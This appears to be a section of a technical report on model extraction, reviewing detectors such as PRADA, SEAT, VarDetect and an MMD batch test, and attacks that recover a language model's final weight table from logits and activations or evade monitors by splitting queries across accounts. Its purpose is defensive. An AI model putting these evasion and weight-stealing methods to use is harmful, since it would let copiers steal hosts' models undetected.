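By the time T-RND sets off an alarm, after 130 of its 102,400 queries, the attacker can already have a copy that mostly agrees with the target. The first 100 queries are real digits, and a copy trained on those alone scored 82.9% for agreement. The other 102,300 queries raised this to 97.9%. Real images helped less on road signs, where agreement was 32.0% after 430 queries.

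A later detector, VarDetect, shows the same pattern. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) blocked each attacker as soon as VarDetect raised an alarm, then measured the copy's accuracy. For an attack that alters real images, the copy of a clothing classifier still reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 84.7% without blocking. Blocking reduced the copy's accuracy much more, from 81.1% to 12.2%, when the attack used unrelated photographs. This is probably because the real images are more useful for training the copy and harder to detect.

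So a host can't assume that blocking an account quickly will protect the model. How much a copier learns from the first 100 queries depends on the task. The figures for digits and clothing come from simple classifiers with ten classes. A large language model has far more behaviour to copy, although someone who wants only one narrow skill may not need to copy much of it.

### What other per-user detectors measure

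PRADA works only when copiers manufacture their inputs. Pal and colleagues point out that it can't detect the most effective attacks, which send ordinary photographs unrelated to the classifier's task, collected for example from the public web. These photographs are not separated by steps of a fixed size, so the distances between them don't produce the spike that PRADA detects. With 100,000 queries and no defence, copies made using such photographs were 94% accurate on road signs and 93% on house numbers, compared with 90% and 71% for copies made using altered images.

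VarDetect deals with this by comparing the user's queries with the classifier's training data. It uses a network to compress each of the user's last 100 images to a short vector, then measures how far this group of vectors is from those of the training images. In tests on clothing, road signs and house numbers, a threshold of 0.5 flagged both manufactured images and unrelated photographs, and let the honest users through. A stricter threshold of 0.25 also flagged honest users on two of the three tasks when they sent similar pictures from classes outside the training data, such as unfamiliar road signs.

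That is a warning for research programmes, where people often send a model inputs it rarely saw in training. The same concern applies to *FDINet* (2023), which also measures how far a user's queries depart from the training data. It uses the features that the model computes from each query and needs just 50 queries.

SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) flags accounts whose queries include too many similar pairs. It finds these pairs with a similarity encoder, a network trained to place related inputs close together. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* explains the idea behind this method, which is that extraction queries often differ from honest ones in how similar they are to each other. In figures that Liu and colleagues collected, SEAT's false positive rate was below 0.05% on 13 sets of honest image queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) had already proposed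 monitoring a user's query history, but to detect attackers who want to fool a model rather than copy it.

An older approach estimates how much the user could have learned. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues developed it for decision trees in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017). A decision tree classifies an input through a series of comparisons, which divide the input space into boxes. In one version, the monitor trains its own tree on the user's queries and the answers they received, then measures how closely that tree matches the original. In another, it tracks how much of each box the user's queries span. Suppose a box runs from 0 to 10 on two features, and the user's queries in it range from 2 to 7 on one and from 1 to 5 on the other. They span 5 × 4 = 20 of the 100 units of area, or 20%. The monitor combines the boxes' percentages, giving more weight to common classes,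 and warns the owner when the total passes a threshold.

| Detector | What it measures for each user | Who might be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Whether distances between queries follow a bell curve | Users who send runs of near-identical inputs |
| SEAT | How many pairs of queries are similar | The same users |
| VarDetect and *FDINet* | How far queries lie from the training data | Users with unusual inputs |
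| Kesarwani and colleagues | How much of the model the answers could reveal | Users with broad interests |

The last column is partly inference, but the objection about broad interests comes from Juuti and colleagues. They note that a legitimate client can explore large areas of the input space, and that nobody had evaluated this method's false alarm rate. They also argue that the method doesn't carry over to neural networks, which divide their inputs in far more complicated ways than a tree does. Still, measuring what a user could have learned has an advantage over looking for odd spacing, because it doesn't depend on how the copier made the queries.

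### What happened on text

Liu and colleagues adapted PRADA to text and tested it on 14 pairings of attacking and honest queries. The attackers sent sentences derived from Wikipedia, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, or medical questions generated to draw out a model's knowledge. The honest queries included film reviews, news items and medical questions that people had put to a chatbot. To measure distances between queries, Liu and colleagues turned each query into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning.

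Under its original protocol, PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest streams and 49.0% of attacking ones. At those rates, in a programme with 90 honest researchers and 10 copiers, it would flag about 46 of the researchers and 5 of the copiers, so an alarm would not help the host identify who was copying.

SEAT did no better at telling honest accounts from attacking ones. It flagged 14.3% of the honest accounts and 15.0% of the attacking ones, although on images it had flagged less than 0.05% of honest accounts.

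Liu and colleagues conclude that the bell-curve test is brittle when applied to text embeddings instead of images. Several of PRADA's assumptions fit text badly, and Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the effects of all of them.

PRADA assumes that the distances between an honest user's queries form a bell curve. A chatbot user may break this assumption by rephrasing one question five times and then changing the subject, which gives several small distances followed by a large one. The car approaching a road sign produced the same kind of pattern. The 51.6% figure is direct evidence that honest text streams often fail the test, whatever the exact reason.

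PRADA also assumes that copiers change their queries in steps of a fixed size. They can add 0.1 to a pixel, but words have no equivalent step. Most of the attackers in this test took sentences or questions from existing text, so their queries resembled the unrelated photographs that PRADA already had trouble with.

PRADA is also hard to apply to language models because it compares each query only with earlier queries that got the same predicted class, such as digits classified as "3". A language model answers in open-ended text and assigns no class, so someone adapting the method has to invent classes or compare every query with all the others. Either choice changes the distances that the test depends on.

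Finally, PRADA raises an alarm only when *W* is too low, which assumes that copying lowers *W*. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption separately, using versions of the detectors they had adapted to text. They set the thresholds from honest traffic and compared flagging deviations only in the expected direction with flagging them in either direction. Checking both directions raised PRADA's average detection rate by 30.4 percentage points, so some copying must have looked more regular than honest use.

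The adapted PRADA worked much better than the original, but still not well. It flagged 7.3% of honest windows and detected 77.8% of windows made up entirely of attack queries. It also needed 1,500 queries per window, whereas the original could start after little more than 100. The copies of a grading skill described earlier took roughly 300 to 2,000 queries, so some of those copiers would have finished before filling one window.

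SEAT's results show most clearly that attacks can contain fewer similar queries than normal use. When Liu and colleagues flagged only accounts with too many similar pairs of queries, the adapted SEAT detected 64.3% of pure attack windows. When they also flagged windows with too few, it detected the remaining attack windows, roughly a third of the total, but its false positive rate rose from 7.0% to 13.0%. A copier trying to learn as much as possible from each query has good reason to avoid repetition, and an honest researcher who tests small variations of one prompt could easily look more repetitive than the copier.

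## Comparing a batch of queries with normal traffic

PRADA compares a user's queries only with each other. A host that has kept past traffic from honest users can also check whether a whole batch of queries resembles that traffic. A question about a drug dose or a sentence from Wikipedia looks harmless on its own, but a batch of 1,500 such queries may have a mix of topics that the host rarely sees. Liu and colleagues built a detector based on this idea, and it did better overall than the six older methods they compared it with.

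The detector scores a batch by its maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the reference traffic. MMD is a general test of whether two samples come from the same source. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) describes it in full. VarDetect, the image detector by Pal and colleagues, also uses MMD, but it compares new queries with training data, while Liu and colleagues compare them with past queries.

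### How the detector works

A sentence encoder first turns each query into an embedding, as in the text version of PRADA. The detector then needs a measure of how similar two embeddings are. It uses

*k* = exp(−*d*² / 2σ²),

where *d* is the distance between the embeddings. The similarity *k* is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls. Liu and colleagues take a base value from the median distance between honest queries, then average the similarities for half, one, two and four times that value, so that the result depends less on one choice of σ.

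For *m* reference queries *x* and *n* window queries *y*, the score is

MMD² = 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) + 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) Σ *k*(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*) − 2/(*mn*) Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*).

The first term is the average similarity between two different reference queries, and the second is the same average for two different queries in the window. The third term, which is subtracted, is twice the average similarity between a reference query and a window query. If both batches come from the same source, a query resembles the other batch about as much as its own, so the terms roughly cancel. If the window contains unusual queries, the third term is too small to cancel the other two.

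Here is an example with σ = 1 and embeddings of only one number. The reference queries are at 0 and 1.

| Window | Similarity inside reference | Similarity inside window | Similarity between them | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries at 0 and 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.803 | 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.803 ≈ −0.39 |
| Queries at 3 and 4 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.039 | 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.039 ≈ 1.13 |

The true discrepancy between two sources can't be negative, but Gretton and colleagues point out that this estimate can be, because it leaves out each query's similarity to itself. The error is large with two queries per batch but small with 1,500, where windows of honest queries score just above or below zero.

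MMD can also detect a difference when the two batches have the same average. Suppose half the queries in a large reference batch are at 0 and half are at 2, while every query in the window is at 1. Both averages are 1, but MMD² is about 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355, because the window is more tightly bunched than the reference.

To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues put 80% of the honest queries in a reference pool and keep the other 20% for testing. They draw two batches of 1,500 queries from the pool, compute MMD² between them, and repeat this 1,000 times. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these 1,000 scores. The detector compares each new window with 20 reference batches and flags it if the average score is above the threshold.

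### Results on 14 pairings

Liu and colleagues reused the 14 pairings of attack and honest queries from their test of PRADA and ran each with three random seeds. For each pairing and seed, they made 50 windows of only honest queries, 50 of only attack queries, and 50 for each of four mixtures of the two. Each window contained 1,500 queries.

| Detector | False positives | Detected at 5% attack queries | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
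|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| Adapted PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The middle three methods come from anomaly detection. They score each query separately, then average the scores over the window. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query is from the centre of the honest queries, relative to how much honest queries vary in that direction. If they vary by 2 units in one direction and 0.5 in another, a query 2 units from the centre is ordinary in the first direction and very unusual in the second. Pseudo-class energy sorts honest queries into clusters and scores a new query by its distances to the cluster centres. DATE uses a small language model trained on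 honest text to spot replaced words.

A single query contains little information these methods can use. Liu and colleagues found that a random attack query scored as more anomalous than a random honest one 70.1% of the time with Mahalanobis distance and 49.5% of the time with DATE, the latter being no better than guessing. Averaging over a window helps, but it discards information about how the queries are arranged. Two windows can have the same average distance from the centre even if one covers many topics and the other only one.

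Mahalanobis distance caught more of the windows with 5% attack queries than MMD did, but it also flagged about one in seven benign windows. Lowering MMD's threshold can provide some of the same sensitivity with far fewer false positives. On five of the pairings, lowering it to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6% and false positives from 0.0% to 1.6%. The results also don't depend much on the encoder. Across five encoders, false positives stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%, and detection at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%.

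### Why small shares need large windows

On the same five pairings, when attack queries made up 5% of the queries, the detection rate was 1.2% with windows of 100 queries and 74.4% with windows of 1,500. When they made up 10%, the rates were 4.8% and 93.6%.

If a fraction *p* of the queries in a window are attack queries, the window's average similarity to any given query shifts by *p* times as much as it would in a pure attack. Because MMD² is a squared measure, the expected score is *p*² times that of a pure attack. A window with 10% attack queries has an expected score 1/100 of a pure attack's, and a window with 5% has 1/400.

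This small signal has to stand out from random variation between honest batches. According to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025), that variation is inversely proportional to the size of the smaller batch when both come from the same source. Increasing that batch from 100 queries to 1,500 therefore reduces the variation fifteenfold. A host can't make up for a short window by comparing it with a million reference queries, because a very large reference batch at best halves the variation.

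As a rough rule, detection should depend on *np*², the window size times the square of the attack share. Halving the share therefore requires a window four times as large for the same detection rate. Conversely, a smaller window requires a higher share, which matters for accounts with few queries. A window of 1,500 with a 10% share has *np*² = 15, and a window of 100 reaches that value at a share of about 39%. This fits the measurements, in which detection stayed near 100% at every window size tested when at least half of the queries were attacks.

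### How far to trust the 0.3%

A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of honest windows, but Liu and colleagues' detector flagged 6 out of 2,100, or about 0.3%. The gap needs explaining because a host that copied the procedure and expected 5% would misjudge its own detector.

The likely reason is that they set the threshold using single comparisons but scored new windows by averaging 20. The variance of a single comparison has four equal parts, one from the window, one from the reference batch, and two from the comparison between them. Averaging over *L* reference batches doesn't change the window's part but divides the other three by *L*, so the variance falls from 4 to 1 + 3/*L*. For *L* = 20 the variance is 1.15, so the standard deviation of honest scores is √(1.15/4) ≈ 54% of its value for single comparisons.

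On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is about 1.64 standard deviations above the average. With the narrower spread, the same threshold is 3.07 standard deviations above the average, so only about 0.1% of honest windows would cross it. The real scores have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, so the actual rate should be somewhat higher.

Liu and colleagues' figures support this. With a single reference batch, the false positive rate was 5.3%, almost exactly the rate the percentile implies. It fell to 0.3% with five batches, 1.1% with ten and 0.3% with twenty. The increase at ten is probably noise, since 0.3% and 1.1% correspond to 2 and 8 windows out of 700. Averaging helps because it removes noise without reducing detection. But a host should average its honest-against-honest scores in the same way before choosing a percentile, so that the percentile matches the actual false positive rate.

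The 2,100 honest windows also provide much less evidence than 2,100 independent windows would. Liu and colleagues drew 50 windows at a time from the same held-out queries. If such a pool held 3,000 queries, two windows of 1,500 would share about 750 of them on average. Eight of the pairings also use only four honest pools. Nearly every detector has the same false positive rate on both pairings that share a pool, which suggests that those pairings used the same honest windows.

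The Mahalanobis results for medical questions show how strongly correlated the detector's results can be for windows from one pool. Over the three seeds, the false positive rate averaged 33.3% with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, which is only possible if one rate was 100% and the other two were 0%. The detector therefore flagged all 50 honest windows under one seed and none under the other two.

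It is therefore safer to count the 30 combinations of honest pool and seed than the windows. Even if all 30 had produced no errors, up to about 10% of new combinations could still produce them, at 95% confidence. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) makes the same correction. Khilar had no false alarms in 960 windows, but they came from only 24 weeks of traffic, so he puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at about 12% instead of 0.3%.

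Khilar also ran the MMD test on real weekly traffic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. He aimed for false alarms in 1% of weeks but got 11.6%. He explains that ordinary users coordinate too. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts. Batches drawn at random from a fixed collection don't have this week-to-week variation.

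A short history may have contributed to the false alarms. Khilar set each threshold from the eight preceding weeks, and if all nine weeks are equally likely to be the highest, the newest will be highest 1 time in 9, or 11%. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because another detector he calibrated the same way had a false alarm rate of 0.7%.

Detection was weaker on this traffic as well. Khilar inserted 50 copying accounts, which made up at least 14% of the accounts in each window. MMD detected them in 60% of weeks when they sent generated maths problems, 32% when they sent coding problems, and 1% when they sent a broad set of instructions. This is a single study by one independent researcher, who had to treat each network address as an account. Still, it is closer to a host's situation than batches drawn from film reviews, and I expect a host's false positive rate to start nearer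 10% than 0.3%.

### Copying, or just a different dataset?

In most of Liu and colleagues' pairings, the queries from honest users and from attackers come from different datasets, so a detector could separate them perfectly by, for example, telling film reviews from Wikipedia text, without measuring anything specific to copying.

Eight of the pairings provide a partial test by combining each of four honest pools with two kinds of attack text, one labelled random and one closer to ordinary Wikipedia text. Each honest pool is the same for both kinds, so any difference in detection comes from the attack text.

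| Honest queries | Random text, 5% share | Wikipedia text, 5% share | Wikipedia text, 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 88.0% | 52.7% | 100.0% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 65.3% | 11.3% | 100.0% |
| Reading questions (SQuAD) | 86.0% | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 90.7% | 4.0% | 51.3% |

With random text, detection at a 10% share was 100% for all four pools. The worst results come from Wikipedia text hidden among SQuAD and BoolQ questions, which are also about Wikipedia articles. The detector measures how much the text differs from normal traffic, so detection at a 5% share falls from about 90% to 4% even though the attacks in both columns serve the same purpose.

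That difference can be superficial. In another pairing, attackers and honest users both sent SQuAD questions, but the attackers wrapped theirs in a template. MMD detected every attack window, even when attack queries made up only 5% of the window. The template alone was probably enough to trigger detection, and an honest researcher who adopted a new prompt template might look much the same.

None of the 14 pairings tests an honest user who brings a new dataset. The honest test windows always come from the same collection as the reference traffic, so the 0.3% applies to honest users who keep sending the same kind of queries as before. Khilar tested a similar case with his own detector, which looks for groups of accounts with related topics. When honest accounts ran a standard maths test through the model, the detector flagged them in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged distillation.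 He concludes that his detector picks up a coordinated change of topic, not extraction.

MMD can still flag a sudden change in what an account sends, which is reasonable for a reviewer to look at. But interpretability researchers often start new projects, so a host needs some other reason to think the change isn't a new project before it treats a high score as evidence of copying.

### Copying queries in the reference traffic

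The detector assumes that the reference traffic contains no attack queries. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of violating this assumption. They added attack queries to the reference pool, recomputed the threshold, and ran the detector on windows of normal queries and windows of attack queries.

| Attack queries in the reference pool | Honest windows flagged | Windows with a 5% share flagged | Windows with a 10% share flagged |
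|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The pattern arises because the expected score depends on the square of the gap between the share of attack queries in the window and the share in the reference. A window with no attack queries compared with a 5% contaminated reference has a gap of 5 points, as does a 5% contaminated window compared with a clean reference, and the detector flags the two about equally often (62.7% and 59.7%). When the shares match, the gap is zero and the detector has no difference to detect. Windows made up entirely of attack queries are so far from all these references that the detector flagged every one.

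In a small research programme where 20 researchers send equal numbers of queries, one researcher copying the model is enough to make 5% of the reference traffic attack queries. The host would then flag most windows of 1,500 pooled queries that contain no attack queries, and miss those that contain the usual 5%.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted set of queries and controlling what enters it later. This partly conflicts with keeping false alarms down. Pal and colleagues suggest that when a security team decides an alarm was false, the host could add that user's samples to the detector's training data. This would keep an honest researcher with unusual interests from being flagged repeatedly. But if the team was wrong, the detector would learn to treat a copier's queries as normal, so the host would be wise to wait a few months before adding the samples.

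### Running it for a few dozen researchers

Comparing batches takes little computing power. One full run by Liu and colleagues, including embedding and calibration, took 396 seconds for 300 windows, or about 1.3 seconds each. The host needs to embed each prompt before deleting it. Liu and colleagues' encoder produces 384 numbers per query, so a window of 1,500 queries takes up about 1.2 MB at 2 bytes per number. Embeddings still reveal what a researcher is working on, so they need the same protection as the prompts.

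The harder problem is the shortage of queries. Suppose a programme has 40 researchers who each send 5,000 queries a year. One researcher takes about four months to fill a window of 1,500 queries, by which time someone copying a narrow skill could have finished. Pooling everyone's queries fills a window in about three days, but a single copier's queries make up only 2.5% of it. By the *np*² rule, a window would need 24,000 queries to detect a 2.5% share as reliably as a window of 1,500 detects a 10% share.

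Scoring each researcher separately in windows of 100 to 300 queries makes more sense. An account that exists mainly to copy the model will fill most of its window with attack queries, and when at least half the queries were attacks, Liu and colleagues' detection rates stayed near 100% even with 100 queries. Windows this small would miss a researcher who mixes a small share of attack queries into other work, unless the host also adds up the evidence over many windows.

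When a host scores researchers separately, it should take one real window of queries from each trusted researcher, compare it with the traffic of all the others, and set the threshold from those scores. Each researcher's queries will differ from everyone else's because they come from a particular project. Honest batches drawn at random from the pooled traffic don't show these differences, so a threshold based on them could flag nearly every researcher in the programme. Leaving a researcher's own queries out of the comparison traffic also prevents a copier from making their own behaviour look normal.

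With 40 such scores, the host can't promise a low false positive rate. If it sets the threshold at the highest score, a new honest researcher has a 1 in 41 chance (about 2.4%) of scoring higher, assuming newcomers resemble the existing group. The host would need 99 trusted researchers for a rate of 1%. More windows from the same 40 people would help only a little, because one person's windows tend to resemble each other.

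A permutation test doesn't solve this shortage. In such a test, the host mixes a researcher's queries with the reference queries, splits the mixture at random many times, and checks whether the real split gives an unusually high MMD. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the test has an exact false positive rate when the samples are exchangeable, meaning that an honest researcher's queries could be swapped with the reference queries without changing anything that matters. Queries about one project don't meet that condition, so the test would correctly detect that the researcher's queries differ from everyone else's, which the host already knew. Similarly, Khilar avoids shuffling accounts or queries because shuffling destroys the coordination between ordinary users that a detector has to tolerate.

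A programme with no past traffic could start by using prompts from published interpretability experiments as its baseline, then replace them with trusted researchers' queries as those accumulate. Until it has enough of those queries to set a threshold, it can use MMD only to rank accounts, and review the highest-scoring one each month. That fixes the workload at 12 reviews a year, whatever the false positive rate. Most of those reviews will probably involve honest people with unusual projects, so the host should tell researchers in advance that a review is routine and doesn't mean anyone suspects them.

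## Monitoring requests for activations and logits

Comparing query topics doesn't help much against someone solving for a model's final weight matrix, because almost any varied text works for that. To detect this kind of copying, a host has to check how many numbers it returned, which points in the model they came from, and how much they varied.

### Logits reveal the model's width

The final weight table is the same for every prompt, and it turns each activation into a much longer list of logits. In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation of 4,096 numbers becomes 128,256 logits. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* exploits this difference in length.

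A toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width, or activation length, of two. The rows of its final table are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Prompt | Last activation | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| C | (3, −1) | 3, −1, 2, 4 |

The logits for C are exactly twice those for A minus those for B. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A's and B's logits, because every possible activation is a mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 3). However many prompts the user sends, only two of the logit vectors are independent, meaning that neither is a mixture of the other. The number of independent vectors is called the rank of the collection. Here the rank is 2, which tells the user the model's width without their ever seeing an activation.

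Because of rounding errors, real logit vectors are never exact mixtures. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these suddenly drop. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, they found the drop at 2,047 using slightly more than 2,048 logit vectors. The estimate was off by at most one for five of the six open models they tried. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because its activations effectively use only 757 directions.

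Returning fewer logits per prompt hides the model's width only if the host returns very few. The attack needs logits for only slightly more tokens than the width, so 5,000 of Llama's 128,256 tokens would be enough.

Logits alone can't determine the table exactly. If someone doubled every weight in the toy table and halved every activation, the logits would stay the same, and many other changes cancel in the same way. Carlini and colleagues recover the table up to an unknown square matrix that mixes its columns. The model's final normalization layer, which rescales each activation before the last multiplication, adds a constraint. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes this constraint as an ellipsoid on which the logits must lie. Carlini and colleagues show that the ambiguity can be reduced to a rotation, but they have no efficient way to do so.

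### Returning activations as well

If the host also returns the activations, the ambiguity disappears. Suppose the first row of the toy table is (*a*, *b*). Prompt A gives 2*a* + *b* = 2 and prompt B gives *a* + 3*b* = 1, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The same two prompts determine the other three rows.

At a width of 4,096, each row has 4,096 unknowns, so 4,096 independent pairs of activations and logits determine the whole table. In Llama-3.1-8B, the table has about 525 million weights, or 6.5% of the model. It makes little difference if the host returns activations from just before the normalization layer, because the copier can do the rescaling and solve for a table that has the normalization layer's weights multiplied into it.

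One long document can supply all the pairs of activations and logits that a copier needs. A transformer computes an activation and a set of logits at every token, so a 5,000-token article gives 5,000 pairs. Carlini and colleagues found that random prompts gave enough independent vectors on the larger models they tested. Vectors from a single article resemble each other more than those from random prompts, so the copier might need more text or more precise numbers. OpenAI once offered a similar option, which returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities) for every token in a prompt, but has since removed it.

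The number of requests therefore depends almost entirely on the endpoint. The last two rows of this table are arithmetic, not measurements.

| What each request returns | Width | Requests needed for the final table |
|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities, with a bias the user can add to chosen tokens | 1,024 (OpenAI's ada) | Under 20 million, costing $4 |
| All logits for the last token | 4,096 | About 4,096 |
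| Activations and all logits for every token | 4,096 | One |

A request limit that would stop the attack on ada would not stop an attack on an endpoint that returns all activations and logits. An attacker can reduce the number of requests more easily than the amount of data. Each logit gives one equation, so solving for 525 million weights takes at least 525 million logits, or about 1.05 GB at 2 bytes each. A host should therefore count the values it returns.

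A monitor could also count how many rows of the table an account could solve. A researcher studying the prompt "The truth is the" may need activations for thousands of tokens but logits for only "truth" and "lie", which expose two of the table's 128,256 rows. Someone copying the table wants every row, but doesn't need every logit alongside an activation. They could first use a logits-only endpoint to recover the table up to an unknown mixing of its columns, then undo the mixing with 4,096 activations and about 4,096 logits for each. Those logits would still cover far more rows than most experiments on specific words.

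The count also has to include separate requests, because a copier could ask for activations and logits for the same document on different days. The host can match these requests by the input's fingerprint, and should do so across accounts.

### What providers and researchers have changed

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. Boyle and colleagues write that the major models no longer accept the specific queries the attack used, although a slower method similar to binary search may still recover logits. These changes protect commercial interfaces by withholding information that a research platform provides when it returns full logits.

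Boyle and colleagues add noise to the logits to hide the model's width, and their failed attempts are useful to hosts considering the same defense. If the noise is different each time, a copier can repeat the same prompt and average the answers. In their tests, independent noise stopped working at about 40 repeats. Multiplying each logit by a random factor between 1 and 11 badly damaged the model's output without hiding the width. Sorting the noise to keep the tokens in their original order also failed, because the sorted noise itself revealed the width.

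They solve this by computing the noise from the last activation with a secret key, so a repeated prompt always gets the same noise. In the version they recommend, they first pass the logits through a function that changes the spacing between them but keeps their order.

This wouldn't protect a platform that also returns exact activations. The activations reveal the width, and a copier can fit the table by least squares, which finds the weights that best match all the pairs of activations and logits. If the host adds noise that differs between prompts, using four times as many pairs should roughly halve the error. Boyle and colleagues designed their method for users who see only logits, and it appears to be untested when users also see activations.

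Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) try to replicate a whole model, not just its last layer, starting from leaked logits. *Clone What You Can't Steal* describes exposed logits as an "often overlooked attack surface". The topics of their queries would again be informative, as they are whenever someone copies a model's behaviour.

### Copying a model by matching its vectors

A copier can also train a new network to reproduce the returned vectors. Dubiński and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One minimizes the squared difference between the copy's vector and the target's. The other, a contrastive method, trains the copy to place each input near the target's vector for that input and away from the target's vectors for other inputs.

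Copying an image encoder takes fewer queries because the encoder gives similar vectors to an image and to cropped or recoloured versions of it. A copier can request one vector and use it as the training target for dozens of altered versions of the image, none of which appear in the host's log.

Dubiński and colleagues copied SimSiam, an encoder that turns a picture into a vector of 2,048 numbers. They judged each copy by training a simple classifier on its vectors. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the original encoder's vectors gave 90.4% accuracy. A copy made with 50,000 queries reached 65.2%, and one with 100,000 reached 68.1%. The gap was much smaller on pictures of clothing, where the original reached 91.2% and the copy made with 100,000 queries reached 89.0%.

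The same method should work on a language model's activations, but a copier would probably get fewer extra training examples from each request. A sentence can't be cropped like an image, and changing one word can change its meaning.

### How B4B turns coverage into noise

Someone copying a whole encoder wants vectors from across its space, whereas an honest user usually has one task, such as recognising clothing, whose vectors occupy a small part of that space. B4B, the defence that Dubiński and colleagues developed, relies on this difference.

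The host uses random projections to divide the space into 4,096 buckets, much like the region codes described earlier, and measures each user's coverage as the fraction of buckets reached. After 50,000 queries, the honest tasks had reached less than 30% of the buckets. A copier sending photographs from ImageNet, a large and varied collection, reached about 80% after roughly 100,000 queries.

If there are too many buckets, nearly every query lands in a new one and coverage is just a count of queries. If there are too few, a simple task fills most of them.

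B4B then adds random noise to each vector before returning it. The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = λ × (exp(ln(α/λ) × *c* / β) − 1),

where *c* is the coverage. The host chooses the noise level α that it wants at coverage β, and λ keeps the noise tiny at low coverage. With the published settings of λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1 and β = 0.8, this simplifies to σ = 10⁻⁶ × (10^(7.5*c*) − 1).

| Coverage | Calculation | Noise σ |
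|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10⁻⁶ × (10^2.25 − 1) | 0.00018 |
| 0.6 | 10⁻⁶ × (10^4.5 − 1) | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻⁶ × (10^6.75 − 1) | 5.6 |

Accuracy on all four honest tasks fell to chance at a σ of about 0.5, which this formula reaches at 76% coverage. A user at 30% coverage would not notice the noise, but a user at 90% would get almost nothing useful.

A copier might keep each account's coverage low by spreading queries over several accounts. B4B therefore gives each account its own random transformation of the vectors. The transformation might shuffle the numbers in a vector, add constants, or apply an affine map, which mixes the numbers with fixed weights and shifts the result. To combine the vectors from two accounts, the copier has to send some of the same inputs through both and work out how one set of vectors maps to the other.

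These are the results on CIFAR10.

| User | Queries | Accuracy without B4B | Accuracy with B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | The whole task | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Copier using ImageNet | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Copier using ImageNet | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Copier using LAION, a web collection | 100,000 | 64.9% | 41.0% |
| Copier with two accounts | 2 × 50,000 | Not reported | 39.6% |
| Copier with six accounts | 6 × 16,700 | Not reported | 26.6% |

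Honest users lost less than one percentage point on every task. The copies got much worse but remained somewhat useful. On the clothing task, a copy made with 100,000 ImageNet queries still scored 69.6% with the defence in place.

A careful copier would also do better than the 12.0% in the table. That copy is worse than the one made with half as many queries because the later vectors were so noisy. The copier could discard those vectors or stop before the noise became serious. B4B therefore limits what one account can usefully collect, and the 50,000-query result is a better estimate of that limit.

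Dubiński and colleagues don't report how many honest users would exceed a given coverage, and each of their honest users worked on a single task. A host could use coverage to trigger an alarm, but it would have to measure the error rates itself. *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage*, by Li, Pu and colleagues, applies the idea of coverage to models that locate objects in pictures, a setting that also differs from interpretability research.

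The noise and the transformations would cause problems on a research platform. If the host shuffled the neurons differently for each account, nobody could check one researcher's report that neuron 512 responds to lies. The transformations would also be easier to undo than on an image encoder. An affine map between two sets of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 unknowns for each output, and one shared document of about 5,000 tokens would supply enough vectors to solve for them. Noise would make the solution less exact, but honest users would get the same noise.

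### Comparing internal features with FDINet

Coverage measures how widely a user's vectors spread, but not whether they are normal for the model. For image classifiers, *FDINet* measures how normal the vectors are, using features from five of the model's layers.

For each class, the host picks as anchors some training images that the model classifies with high confidence. When the model labels a new image "airplane", FDINet measures how far the image is from every airplane anchor at each of the five layers. With 100 anchors per class, as in the CIFAR10 test, this gives 500 distances. A small network uses those distances to classify the query as honest or copying. FDINet averages the results over a batch of queries and flags the account if the average is more than three standard deviations above the average for honest data.

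The tests covered six attacks on four classifiers: everyday objects, road signs, faces and skin diseases.

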